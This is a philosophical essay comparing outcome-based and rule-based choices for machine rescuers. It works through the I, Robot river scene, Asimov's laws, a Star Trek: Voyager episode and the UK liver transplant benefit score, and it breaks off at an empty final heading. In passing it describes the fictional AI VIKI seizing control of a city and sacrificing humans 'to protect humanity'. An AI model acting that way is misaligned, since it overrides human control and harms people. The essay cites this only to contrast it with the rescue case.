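# Moral theory in machine rescue choices between people with unequal chances of survival

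## What is a rescue dilemma with unequal risks, and why put a machine in it?

A rescue dilemma is a choice in which several people are in danger, the rescuer cannot save them all, and saving one of them does not require harming another. Lifeguards face such choices, as do doctors sorting casualties after a crash. The choice gets harder when one person is more likely than another to survive if helped. Philosophers disagree about whether the rescuer should go where help is most likely to work. Their disagreement partly follows the divide between moral theories that judge acts by their results and those that judge them by duties, rights or fair procedures. Some writers and researchers have put a machine in the rescuer's place to ask which kind of theory it follows and which it ought to follow.

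They often start from a scene in *I, Robot*, Alex Proyas's 2004 film set in Chicago in 2035, where humanoid robots do people's chores. Del Spooner, a police detective, explains why he distrusts the robots to Susan Calvin, who works on robot psychology for the company that makes them. TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of fiction, has the fullest account of the story. A truck driver fell asleep at the wheel and hit Spooner's car and the one next to it, and both cars went into the river. The driver of the other car died in the collision. Sarah, the twelve-year-old in that car, had only minor injuries but could not get out. A passing NS-4, an older robot model, came to help and worked out that it could not save both Spooner and Sarah. Spooner shouted at it to save the girl, but it pulled him out and Sarah drowned.

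The robot had put Spooner's chance of survival at 45% and Sarah's at 11%. Spooner accepts that this made him "the logical choice", as quoted in The Daily Beast, but he still thinks the robot chose wrongly. He tells Calvin that Sarah was "somebody's baby", that 11% was "more than enough", and that "a human being would have known that."

### What the percentages measure

People who retell the scene describe the two numbers differently. The philosopher Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, describes them as the chances that each person "could be saved", and the film magazine Cinemore similarly describes them as the robot's chances of saving each person. TV Tropes and The Daily Beast call them chances of survival. The difference matters because each person has two chances of survival, one if the rescuer goes to them and another if the rescuer goes to the other person.

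The *chance if helped* is the probability that a person survives if the rescuer goes to them. The *chance if left* is the probability that they survive if the rescuer goes to someone else. Subtract the one from the other and the result is the *gain in chance*, which is the difference the rescuer makes to that person. Suppose a man is clinging to a branch in a flood while a woman near him is going under:

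| | Chance if helped | Chance if left | Gain in chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man on the branch | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Woman going under | 30% | 0% | 30 points |

The man has a much better chance of surviving if helped, but the branch may hold without help. If the rescuer goes to him, the expected number of survivors is 0.60 + 0 = 0.60. If the rescuer goes to her, it is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. A rescuer who looks only at the first column goes to the man, and fewer people survive on average.

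Nobody in the film mentions the chances of survival without help, and the 45% and 11% are most naturally read as chances with help. Sarah's chance without help was presumably close to zero, since she could not get out of a sinking car. Spooner's is less clear. He was badly hurt, but he was conscious and able to shout, and according to TV Tropes he might have found his own way out. If his chance without help was also zero, the gains from rescue are 45 and 11 points, and the missing numbers don't affect the comparison. Anyone who compares 45 with 11 directly is assuming this.

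### Rescue and sacrifice

Outcome-based choice means choosing the act with the best expected results. Philosophers call the general view consequentialism, and its most familiar form is utilitarianism, which measures results in happiness or welfare. Consequentialists disagree about whether expected or actual results make an act right. In classic utilitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, rightness depends on actual consequences, foreseen or not, but a rescuer can use only expected ones to decide. Rule-based choice, which philosophers call deontology, means choosing by duties, rights or fair procedures that do not reduce to producing the best results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), deontologists hold that a choice is right because it conforms to a moral norm, and on the most familiar versions of the view, some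 choices are forbidden however good their effects.

The usual way to show where consequentialism and deontology disagree is a sacrificial dilemma, in which saving some people requires harming someone else. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, five people in a hospital will die without transplants, and a surgeon could save them all by taking organs from a healthy sixth patient. If only the six lives are at stake, consequentialism seems to require the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. Deontologists forbid this, either because it is a killing or because it uses the patient merely as a means to other people's good.

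That ban does not apply to the river case, because the NS-4 neither injures nor uses Sarah. One test for whether a rescuer uses someone is whether the rescue would still work if that person were not there. The surgeon needs the healthy patient's body, whereas the robot could have pulled Spooner out just as well if Sarah had never been on the road. Without some such limit on their prohibitions, deontologists could hardly allow any rescue that leaves somebody behind. *Deontological Ethics* says that a rescuer can surely justify not throwing a rope to one person in order to save two others in equal need, and that a deontology that ruled this out would be "wildly counterintuitive".

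*I, Robot* also contains a sacrificial dilemma, which is easy to confuse with the rescue dilemma. VIKI, the robot company's central computer, uses the robots to seize control of the city because it has concluded that people are destroying themselves. "To protect humanity, some humans must be sacrificed," it explains. A user-written page on IMDb describes this as the river calculation on a larger scale, since both the NS-4 and VIKI go by the odds. The arithmetic is similar, but VIKI has people hurt in order to protect others, while the NS-4 hurts no one. A viewer can therefore consistently condemn VIKI and think the NS-4 did well, and a viewer who thinks the NS-4 did badly needs a different objection from the one that condemns VIKI.

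Psychologists have a further reason to prefer rescue dilemmas. In the standard trolley experiment, the subject can either divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or do nothing. Doing nothing counts as the deontological answer, but a subject who gives it may be following a rule against killing or may just be reluctant to act. *Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) opens with the river case and then presents a dilemma that avoids this problem. Two drunk motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, all three end up in the sea, and a lifeguard has time to reach either the pair or the fisherman. Both of the lifeguard's options are rescues. The same is true of the NS-4's options, which do not include doing nothing.

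Even when a rescue involves no killing, the theories can disagree about several things. The most obvious is the odds. They matter to an outcome-based rescuer because they change the expected result, while a rule-based rescuer may deny that a person who is harder to save has a weaker claim to rescue. Some philosophers would hold a lottery to make the choice fair. The theories can also disagree about age. An outcome-based rescuer can count the fact that Sarah had more years ahead of her than Spooner, but Spooner seems to think that a child should be saved before an adult whatever the expected result. Most people also think a parent may save their own child instead of two strangers' children, a permission that deontologists can accommodate more easily than consequentialists. Finally, Spooner's shout raises the question of whether, if he had a claim to rescue, he could give it up in Sarah's favour.

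Consequentialists and deontologists disagree among themselves. Some consequentialists hold that an outcome's goodness depends partly on how benefits are distributed among people, so they can take fairness into account. Deontologists disagree about whether to save two people or one. Many would save the greater number, but others would toss a coin, perhaps a weighted one, or regard either choice as acceptable. We therefore can't predict whom a machine will rescue just from knowing that it is "rule-based".

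### Why a machine

A human diver could have faced the same choice between the two cars, but the reason for the diver's choice would be hard to identify, since the diver might have gone to the nearer car or to the face that was visible. A fictional robot acts on a rule that somebody wrote, and the story's writer can tell the audience each person's chance of survival. The philosopher Mukerji, in *Why moral philosophers should watch sci-fi movies*, distinguishes Sonny, the one robot in the film that can choose to disobey its programming, from all the others, which carry out their code without any leeway. The NS-4 is one of the others. Grau adds that programmers have an obvious reason to like utilitarianism for such machines. The theory's founder, Jeremy Bentham, proposed a "hedonic calculus" that turns right and wrong into a matter of numbers, which a programmer can work with.

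The robot's rule is less explicit than it looks, though. The film's robots officially follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. This doesn't settle the choice in the river, because whichever person the robot goes to, the other comes to harm. The comparison of percentages must come from somewhere else, and commentators have had to guess where. The Daily Beast credits the robot with Asimov's later "zeroth" law, which protects humanity as a whole. Mukerji points out that this law does not come up in the film, and suggests that the robot reasons "presumably on a utilitarian basis". Viewers are therefore inferring the rule from the choice, even though the machine was built to be easy to understand.

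People are also less likely to excuse a robot than a human rescuer. If a human had frozen on the riverbank or grabbed whoever was closest, most people would make allowances for panic or exhaustion. Sundvall and colleagues suggest that when a robot does nothing in a dilemma, people may wonder why anyone gave it the job. Since a robot doesn't panic or tire, people are left to judge the rule it follows and whoever chose that rule.

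Those people also chose the rule for every copy of the robot. The company in the film mass-produces its robots and has large numbers of them on the streets by 2035. A human diver decides once, at one river, whereas a rule built into every robot is closer to a policy. Suppose the same accident happened a hundred times, and whoever the robot left always died. About 45 people would live if the robots always went to the person with better odds, and about 11 if they always went to the child. That is a powerful argument for the NS-4's rule. But because human rescuers are inconsistent, someone in Sarah's position would occasionally have a chance with them, while under the NS-4's rule she would have none in any of the hundred accidents.

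Mukerji notes that anyone who builds inflexible robots must decide in advance which rules to encode, and thinks that applied ethicists gave this question no serious attention when the film came out. The question is no longer confined to fiction. People still controlled most rescue robots when Sundvall and colleagues wrote in 2023, but the psychologists expected that such robots could become autonomous.

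### A film scene as a test of a theory

Mukerji defends relying so heavily on a summer blockbuster by pointing to how moral philosophers ordinarily test a theory. They describe a situation in which someone must choose between a few options, chosen so that people have a strong intuition about at least one of them. Then they work out what the theory requires in that situation. The theory gains support if this matches the intuition and loses support otherwise. Following the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, Mukerji argues that a film can present such a situation, often more vividly and in more detail than a paragraph in a journal.

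In the river case, those steps test utilitarianism, which favours saving Spooner. If the viewer shares Spooner's intuition that the robot should have saved Sarah, that would be evidence against utilitarianism, or at least against building it into rescue robots. Mukerji is careful about how much this proves and says that not every philosopher will accept it. Other researchers have since collected test material from fiction in bulk. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which aims to improve the behaviour of real robots, catalogues decisions that machines make in films, comics and television series, and files the objections to them under headings such as "questionable risk assessment".

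The intuition is the weak step in the argument. Mukerji warns that viewers may favour robots like Sonny because they have grown fond of him, not because they have thought the matter through. The warning applies at least as well to the river rescue. The audience hears about it from the film's hero, who has survivor's guilt and wears the dead girl's necklace. The audience learns Sarah's name and age, but knows the robot only as an NS-4. The intuition may not be very widespread either. Grau is not sure that Spooner's anger makes good sense, and The Daily Beast responds to Spooner's line about what a human being would have known with "But would we?"

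The film's vivid details also make it a less controlled case. A philosopher designing one would probably state each person's chance of surviving if left, then change one feature at a time. One version might have two adults with chances of 45% and 11%, and another an adult and a child with equal odds. In the film, Sarah has the worse odds and is also a child, and Spooner, who has the better odds, is begging the robot to save her. A viewer who wants Sarah saved might be responding to the odds, thinking that 11% is chance enough, but might instead be moved by her age or by Spooner's plea.

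## Whom does an outcome-based machine save?

An outcome-based machine tries to save the person whose rescue has the best expected result, but its programmers have to decide what counts as a result. They could count survivors, years of life or happiness. They also have to decide whether to include the chance that the person left behind survives anyway. In the river case most of these choices favour Spooner, but that chance is not given, and it could reverse the answer.

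### Survivors and years of life

The simplest outcome-based machine chooses the rescue with the highest expected number of survivors. If neither person can survive without help, going to Spooner gives 0.45 expected survivors and going to Sarah gives 0.11, so the machine goes to Spooner. Age doesn't affect this calculation, so with the same odds it would still choose Spooner if he were ninety.

A machine could instead count expected life-years, multiplying each person's chance of survival by the years they would have left. The film doesn't give those years, but if Sarah would have 70 left and Spooner 45, going to Sarah is worth 0.11 × 70 = 7.7 life-years and going to Spooner is worth 0.45 × 45 = 20.25. Sarah's extra years are far too few to make up for her lower chance of survival.

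Spooner's chance of survival is 0.45 / 0.11 = 4.09 times Sarah's, so the machine would go to her only if her survival counted for more than 4.09 times as much as his, in whatever units it uses. Her seventy remaining years are only 1.56 times his forty-five, and she would need about 184 for the machine to choose her. But if Spooner had fewer than about 17 years left, as a man of around seventy might, the life-year machine would go to Sarah at the same odds.

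### Joy, grief and pot odds

A utilitarian would want to count happiness, since years are a crude measure of what a life is worth. Grau considers whether Spooner might be angry because the robot miscalculated the happiness at stake. Grau compares the choice to "pot odds" in poker, where a player with a weak hand can be right to stay in if the pot is large enough relative to the bet. Sarah was unlikely to survive, but saving her might have produced more happiness. She had a long life ahead of her and was probably capable of great joy, while Spooner is cynical and grumpy. Many friends and relatives might have mourned her, while Spooner has few friends, some disgruntled exes and one elderly grandmother.

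The difference in years supplies a factor of 1.56, so joy and grief would have to supply another factor of about 2.6 to reach the 4.09 threshold. If joy alone supplied that factor, every year of Sarah's life would need to be 2.6 times as good as a year of Spooner's, and his grumpiness is weak evidence for a difference that large.

Counting grief helps Sarah's case, but less than one might expect. If the unit is a year of Spooner's life, saving him is worth 45 and saving Sarah has to be worth more than 184 for the machine to choose her. If her years are 1.5 times as good as his, they come to 105, so sparing her family and friends their grief would have to be worth more than 79 units. If two close relatives would each lose half the happiness of their next forty years, that adds 40, about half of what is needed. Grief over Spooner also raises the value needed to choose Sarah, by more than four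 units for each unit of grief, because he is so much more likely to be saved. If his death would take the equivalent of five good years from his grandmother, saving Sarah would have to be worth about another 20 units.

Counting dependants probably favours Spooner too. A twelve-year-old rarely has any, while a man in his thirties often does, and other people may rely on a police detective's work. Spooner later defeats VIKI as well, although the NS-4 could not have known that he would. It isn't clear that a utilitarian should welcome that defeat, since Grau points out that the film gives no reason to think VIKI's calculations were wrong.

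Someone determined to save Sarah could still choose numbers that favor her, but they would have to assume that she is very happy, that the man is very unhappy and that a large family would grieve for her. A robot at a riverbank would have to know all this within seconds. Grau calls the pot-odds reading "a bit of a stretch", and the arithmetic supports this. He thinks Spooner more likely objects to the robot's calculating at all, in which case a better calculation would not satisfy him.

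### The chance of surviving without help

In all these sums, whoever the robot leaves is certain to die. Suppose instead that Spooner had a 40% chance of surviving if left, and Sarah had none. Helping him would raise his chance by 5 points, to 45%, while helping her would raise hers by 11 points, to 11%, so the robot should now go to Sarah. The expected number of survivors is also higher if it goes to Sarah (0.11 + 0.40 = 0.51) than if it goes to Spooner (0.45).

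| What the machine counts | Going to Spooner | Going to Sarah | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, if nobody survives alone | 0.45 | 0.11 | Spooner |
| Life-years, if nobody survives alone | 20.25 | 7.7 | Spooner |
| Survivors added, if Spooner has a 40% chance if left | 0.05 | 0.11 | Sarah |
| Life-years added, if Spooner has a 40% chance if left | 2.25 | 7.7 | Sarah |

The moral theory is the same in the first and third rows. Only Spooner's chance if left has changed.

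A machine that counts survivors would choose differently if Spooner's chance of surviving without rescue were above 34%. If it counted life-years instead, using the same estimates of 70 and 45 remaining years, the threshold would be about 28%. It is hard to believe that a badly injured man's chance was so high. If it was 34%, a robot strong enough to pull him out would have added only 11 percentage points. So the NS-4 probably made the right choice by its own standard.

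### A working example: who gets a liver

Doctors who allocate donated organs face a slower version of this problem. A liver can usually go to only one patient, and some of the others will die waiting. Since March 2018 the United Kingdom has used a formula based on how much difference a transplant would make to each patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists its aims as more life-years from each transplanted liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

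NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) contains the current rules. When a liver becomes available from a donor whose brain has died, software predicts how long each eligible adult with chronic liver disease or liver cancer would survive with that liver and how long they would survive without a transplant. It subtracts the second prediction from the first to get the Transplant Benefit Score. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if that offer falls through, the liver goes to the next patient on the list. The predictions use sixteen facts about the patient, including age and several blood measurements, and six about the donor and the match.

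The designers had considered using either prediction alone. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They simulated who would get livers under each model and under the two combined. Applied to the river case, the waiting-list model favours whoever has the lowest chance if left, and the transplant model favours whoever has the highest chance if helped, as the NS-4 did. The combined score favours whoever would gain the most from help. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, the benefit-based rule reduced waiting-list deaths in simulation and produced the most life-years across the population.

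The system as a whole is less purely outcome-based than its score. The most urgent patients come first, and those among them with a compatible blood group are ranked by waiting time. The software also assigns about one liver in ten, chosen at random, to a separate list for patients with less typical reasons for needing a transplant, such as unbearable itching. That list is also ordered by waiting time. But for most adults on the ordinary list, the predicted gain decides who gets the first offer.

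### Why a life-year score disadvantaged the young

The British score tended to favour older patients, although a formula meant to maximise life-years should favour younger ones, who have more years to gain. In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace this to the score counting only survival within the first five years. Most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of those years with a transplant, whatever their age. Younger patients tend to survive longer without one, so their predicted gain is smaller.

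Some invented figures make the effect easier to see. Only the 4.5 comes from Narayanan and colleagues.

| | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old, first five years | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 65-year-old, first five years | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 30-year-old, whole life | 6 | 30 | 24 |
| 65-year-old, whole life | 2.5 | 12 | 9.5 |

The five-year score puts the 65-year-old well ahead, while a lifetime score would put the 30-year-old ahead by an even wider margin. A five-year limit would also remove Sarah's advantage in years in the river case, because her 70 years and Spooner's 45 would both count as five. A machine that counts life-years would then choose as if it counted only survivors.

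The designers chose five years because they lacked data for longer periods. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the formula undercounted the years younger patients stood to gain. That is an objection to how the designers measured outcomes. The group also said that younger patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives, which is closer to a claim about fairness. Extending the period would address that claim only insofar as younger patients also stood to gain more years.

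The problem became widely known in 2023. That November, the Financial Times reported on Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who discovered by accident that a score would decide the order in which patients were offered livers. Doctors could not override the score, and patients could not appeal it. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. According to a BBC figure cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*, younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

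The score did not cause all of that gap, because younger patients also waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. A 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, quoted by a group of patient charities in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), is better evidence against the score. It found that some older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the British waiting list would have had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease.

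The scheme may nonetheless have saved lives. Narayanan and colleagues accept follow-up studies that found it saved more lives than the system it replaced. They suspect this is because it identifies the patients in most danger, or because livers now go to a national list instead of a regional one. Predicted survival with a transplant is about the same for nearly everyone, so that half of the formula has little influence on the ranking. Later figures are less clear. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of adult patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% after the change, compared with 10% to 11% before it.

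### What has changed since 2023

In March 2025, British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to a review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form. *NLOS Review*, a statement by charities, asked for more weight on life-years beyond the five-year limit and for the score to include quality of life on the waiting list. Some of the patients it quotes describe years of merely existing.

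Adding quality of life is risky because it can raise or lower a patient's score. A patient whose misery a transplant would cure stands to gain more, but a lasting disability makes each added year count for less. Narayanan and colleagues warn that other health formulas that adjust life-years for quality give disabled people lower priority. Grau's pot-odds sum similarly gives Spooner a lower score for being grumpy.

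By September 2025 the reviewers had drafted recommendations, which PSC Support describes and largely welcomes in *NLOS*. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in fairly young adults. The draft proposed a score based on need, an appeals process and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. A needs-based score would give more weight to a patient's chance of survival without a transplant and less to how much a transplant would improve it. If Narayanan and colleagues are right that the present score already mostly measures need, this may be a smaller change than it sounds.

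The policy that took effect on October 3, 2025 still used the difference between the two predictions, with age among the inputs. In December, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe had earlier criticized the score in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023).

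### How wrong could the robot's numbers be?

The NS-4's estimates might also have been wrong. If the machine judges outcomes by the number of survivors and neither person would survive without rescue, it should choose Sarah only if her true chance is higher than Spooner's. If only one estimate was wrong, either her true chance would have to be above 45% instead of 11%, or his would have to be below 11% instead of 45%. If the robot overrated him and underrated her by the same amount, each estimate would have to be off by more than 17 percentage points. These are big errors, but perhaps not impossible for a robot looking into two sinking cars.

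A smaller error in the estimates would change the machine's choice if it counted life-years instead of survivors. With 70 years at stake for Sarah and 45 for Spooner, it would favour Sarah if her true chance were above 29%, or if her chance were about 11 points higher than estimated and his about 11 points lower. Several moderate errors could also combine to change the result. Suppose Spooner's chance was really 35% with help and 15% without, and Sarah's was 20% with help and zero without. Help would raise each person's chance by 20 points, so a machine counting survivors would have no reason to prefer either.

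Uncertainty alone doesn't change the answer. If Spooner's chance could be anywhere from 25% to 65%, but was 45% on average, going to him would still give 0.45 expected survivors. Errors that consistently favour one kind of person are a bigger problem for an outcome-based machine, and the liver score had one. Its designers used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different data. Narayanan and colleagues report that, all else equal, the formula predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for one without. This made a transplant seem less beneficial for cancer patients, and during the scheme's first three years they rarely got livers through the score.

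New estimates corrected for this in October 2022. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), while producing them the statisticians got unexpected results from an attempt to update the model, which led them to examine which year's patients they were using as the baseline. In May 2023 the organisation also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer.

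The NS-4 was comparing a man with a child, and its makers might well have estimated the two's chances of survival from different sets of accidents. Each estimate could then look reasonable even though the comparison was wrong, and every NS-4 would repeat the mistake. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* gives this kind of difficulty as part of the reason most countries have ranked liver patients mainly by urgency, which requires predicting only what happens without a transplant. Ranking by urgency would not help the NS-4 choose if both people were certain to drown unless rescued.

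## Whom does a rule-based machine save?

Rule-based theories differ on the river case. A rule that puts children first favours Sarah, a rule against age discrimination favours neither her nor Spooner, and the laws that officially govern the NS-4 don't settle the choice. Spooner's best rule-based complaint may be that the robot ignored his request to save Sarah, which has little to do with her age or her odds of survival.

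### The Three Laws in the river

On a strict reading, the NS-4 breaks Asimov's First Law whichever person it saves, so that law gives it no basis for choosing. The Second Law requires a robot to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The Daily Beast wrote that Asimov "circumvented the whole notion of morality" with these laws, but they don't settle whom the robot should save from the river. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as tests of an engineering design and counts deadlock within a single law among the design's faults. Clarke's example is a robot that cannot protect one of two people in equal danger without sacrificing the other.

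The First Law can also be read more leniently. It forbids letting someone come to harm *through inaction*, and a robot pulling Spooner out of a car is not inactive. On this reading, the NS-4 obeys the law whichever person it saves and breaks it only if it stays on the bank, so the law still doesn't rank the victims.

Clarke collects some supplementary principles from Asimov's other stories. In one story, robots "go by numbers" because judging people's talents or usefulness would take so long that the robot could not act. Counting people does not settle a choice between one person and another. In another story, a robot tells a man that it must guard his safety over anyone else's, but the NS-4 was only passing and had no special tie to Spooner or Sarah. Clarke finds the stories inconsistent about how a robot should compare a likely small harm with an unlikely large one.

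### Robots caught in the middle

Asimov's robots weigh their laws against each other instead of simply applying them in order. In *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), Powell and Donovan, engineers on Mercury, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, and hours later Speedy is running in circles around it. Powell works out that each law sets up a "potential" in a robot's brain, which can be stronger or weaker. Speedy was expensive, so its makers strengthened the Third Law (self-preservation). Donovan gave the order casually, which left the Second Law (obedience) weak. Carbon monoxide near the pool could corrode Speedy, and the danger grows as it gets closer. At a certain distance, the drive to turn back balances the order to go on, and Speedy keeps to that distance.

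The engineers try to increase the danger to Speedy by throwing jars of a chemical that gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat, but he only retreats to a new point of balance and drifts back when the gas disperses. Powell then walks so far into the sun that he cannot get back alive by himself. The First Law outweighs the other two, so Speedy carries him into the shade.

In the river case the First Law would pull the robot towards both cars. If the pulls were equal, a robot built like Speedy might hover between the cars while both people drowned. Engineers have since watched a real laboratory robot hesitate in much the same way. If one pull were stronger, the robot would follow it. *Runaround* does not settle whether a person's odds affect the pull, but Clarke mentions a hint from another story, in which a robot that knows it cannot prevent a harm will not destroy itself trying, because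 the First Law no longer applies. So the pull disappears when the chance of success is zero. It would be natural for the pull to weaken gradually as the chance falls, though Asimov doesn't say so. The NS-4 would then go to Spooner even if nobody had programmed it with utilitarianism.

By his 1983 novel *The Robots of Dawn*, Asimov had given advanced robots a way to break exact ties. They compare the harms and, if these are equal, choose one option "in a completely unpredictable way" (quoted in Clarke) and stick to it. This resembles a coin toss, but its purpose is to keep the robot working, not to be fair to the people in danger. It also wouldn't help Sarah, because the two chances of survival, 45% and 11%, are not equal.

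The novel also contains the more recognisably deontological principle that harm a robot causes generally counts for more than harm it allows. This would weigh against VIKI's takeover of the city, but it does not apply to the river rescue, where the robot causes neither person's danger.

### A tie in sickbay

In "Latent Image", an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager* first broadcast in January 1999, the Doctor, a medical program that appears as a hologram, discovers that Captain Janeway and the crew deleted part of his memory to stop him breaking down. After an attack on an away mission, he had two equally critically injured patients, Ensigns Harry Kim and Ahni Jetal, and could treat only one. Rather than choose at random, he treated Kim, who was his friend, and Jetal died on the operating table. The Doctor came to believe that the friendship had decided his choice, and his guilt set up a conflict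 in his ethical programming. When the crew restore the memories, he breaks down again, and Janeway finally decides to let him keep them and work through what he did.

Under an outcome-based theory that counts only survivors, the Doctor has nothing to feel guilty about, because the patients were equally badly hurt and treating either had about the same expected result. But a doctor on duty is supposed to be impartial, and if he chose Kim out of friendship, he broke that rule. He could have followed it and still treated Kim, for example by tossing a coin. He would then have had no reason to reproach himself, even though Jetal would still have died.

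The NS-4's choice is easier to defend than the Doctor's, because it chose Spooner for his better odds of survival and not for who he was. Spooner therefore can't accuse it of favouritism, and he needs some other rule to object to its choice.

### Can an order break the tie?

The most obvious candidate is the Second Law, since Spooner screamed "save her! Save her!", as The Daily Beast quotes him. *Runaround* has a close parallel. While Powell is out in the sun, the old robot he rode there comes after him. He wants Speedy to rescue him, so he orders the old robot to stay away and then to stop. It keeps coming because he is in danger and the First Law overrides his order.

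However, Powell's robot had only one person to protect, and obeying him would have meant letting him die. Spooner ordered the NS-4 to attempt a different rescue. Whether that order conflicts with the First Law depends on how much the law requires. If it only forbids doing nothing, either rescue satisfies it, and the NS-4 broke the Second Law by disobeying. If it requires the robot to prevent as much harm as it can expect to, the NS-4 was right to ignore Spooner, because going to Sarah would have lowered the chance of a successful rescue by 34 percentage points. An order could then decide whom to save only when the odds were equal. The law's wording fits the weaker requirement better, but Asimov's robots do weigh harms against each other, so the NS-4 behaved much as they would.

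Orders would also make poor tie-breakers in general. Under the Second Law, a frightened man's shout of "save me" would count as much as Spooner's order did, while an unconscious person could give no order at all. Clarke points out that two people can give contradictory orders of equal force, in which case the deadlock under the First Law would recur under the Second. A robot would also have to decide whose orders count. In one late story, two robots decide to obey whoever is fit to command by mind, character and knowledge, and one of them comes to judge the other fitter than any human.

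### Children first, or no discrimination by age

A "children first" rule would have the machine try to save Sarah, as Spooner wants. The best defence of the rule is that Sarah had lived for only twelve years and Spooner for perhaps three times as long. Philosophers and health economists call this the fair innings argument, and the patient group that objected to the liver score used a version of it. It is easy to confuse with counting life-years, but the two can lead to different choices. If a twelve-year-old with an illness that will kill her within a year and a healthy man of thirty-five have equal odds of rescue, a machine that counts life-years would try to save the man, while someone who cares about fair innings would try to save the girl because she has had less life so far.

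Deciding how much the odds should matter is difficult. A robot that always put children first would leave a man with a 99% chance to try for a child with a 1% chance. In a hundred such accidents, about one child would survive instead of 99 men. Spooner doesn't seem to want this, since his remark that 11% was "more than enough" implies that some lower number would not have been. But if the cut-off were 10%, a child with a 10% chance would take priority over almost anyone, while a child with a 9% chance would get no special treatment. The designers could avoid this sudden jump by counting a child's survival as worth some multiple of an adult's, and any multiple above 4.09 would send the robot to Sarah. The robot would then be comparing expected results again, with extra weight given to children.

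Other rule-based thinkers would forbid the robot to consider age. On this view, anyone who wants to go on living loses everything they have left by dying, whether that is seventy years or seven, so their claims to rescue are equal. This rule removes one argument for saving Sarah but doesn't determine whom to save, so the robot would still have to decide by the odds of survival or a coin toss.

The rule is also harder to follow than it looks. A robot might use Sarah's age to estimate how long she could hold her breath, just as the liver score uses a patient's age to predict survival. A designer could reply that age is only evidence about her chances and does not affect how much her life counts. That would be reasonable if the estimates were accurate, but it would not console a group of people who were always given lower priority because of their age.

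### Help the nearest

A robot could go to whoever is closest. This rule has advantages, even if it sounds like an evasion. The robot needn't judge anyone's worth or estimate anyone's chances, and it loses no time deciding. When several robots arrive at once, the rule also helps spread them out. The nearest person often has the best chance of survival anyway, because the robot gets there sooner.

The truck knocked both cars into the same stretch of river, so the robot was probably about as far from Spooner as from Sarah. If one was nearer, the rule would favour that person for an undeserved reason, though neither could object to it as prejudice. Choosing by nearness is a sort of natural lottery, which is fair only if people's positions are a matter of luck. If a company stationed most of its robots in rich districts, people in poor ones would rarely be the nearest.

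### Who caused the danger

Many people think someone who wrongfully creates a danger should have lower priority for rescue. In *Reciprocity, Inequality, and Unsuccessful Rescues*, Eskens (2023) presumes that people in equal danger, and equally hard to save, should have equal chances of rescue unless they came to be in danger in ways that differ morally. In one example, Beth ties Anne to a trolley track to kill her, then gets stuck on another track while running away. A bystander can save only one of them, and Eskens holds that it should be Anne.

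People who cause a danger through no fault of their own don't thereby weaken their claim to rescue. Eskens imagines two people crossing a footbridge that they have every reason to think is safe. One of them steps on a weak spot and the bridge collapses, but that person's claim to rescue is no weaker than the other's. The same goes for Spooner and Sarah, since the truck driver fell asleep and neither of them did anything wrong. Nor does Spooner's claim seem weaker because he chose to drive, whereas Sarah went where an adult took her. Eskens discusses a related view, common among philosophers, that people who lose a deliberate gamble have a weaker claim to help than people struck by plain bad luck, but driving home is hardly a deliberate gamble.

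Responsibility would matter if Spooner had got free, dived for Sarah and become trapped beside her. Eskens considers a similar failed rescue. Anne is stuck on a track and has a 30% chance of being saved by someone else. Beth could raise that to 70% by trying to help, at the risk of getting stuck herself. She tries but gets stuck too, and a third person can now save only one of them. Eskens argues that Anne owes Beth something for the attempt, and that the rescuer may meet that obligation on Anne's behalf by favouring Beth. By analogy, the robot could favour Spooner even if his odds were no better than Sarah's, though it is less clear that a twelve-year-old can owe an adult a share of her chance to live.

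Asimov's robots could not apply a responsibility rule because, in a passage that Clarke quotes, a robot "may not judge whether a human being deserves death". This restriction is probably wise for a machine with a few seconds to act. The robot in the river might see two people and a truck, but it would have to guess who had been asleep.

### Could Spooner give up his claim?

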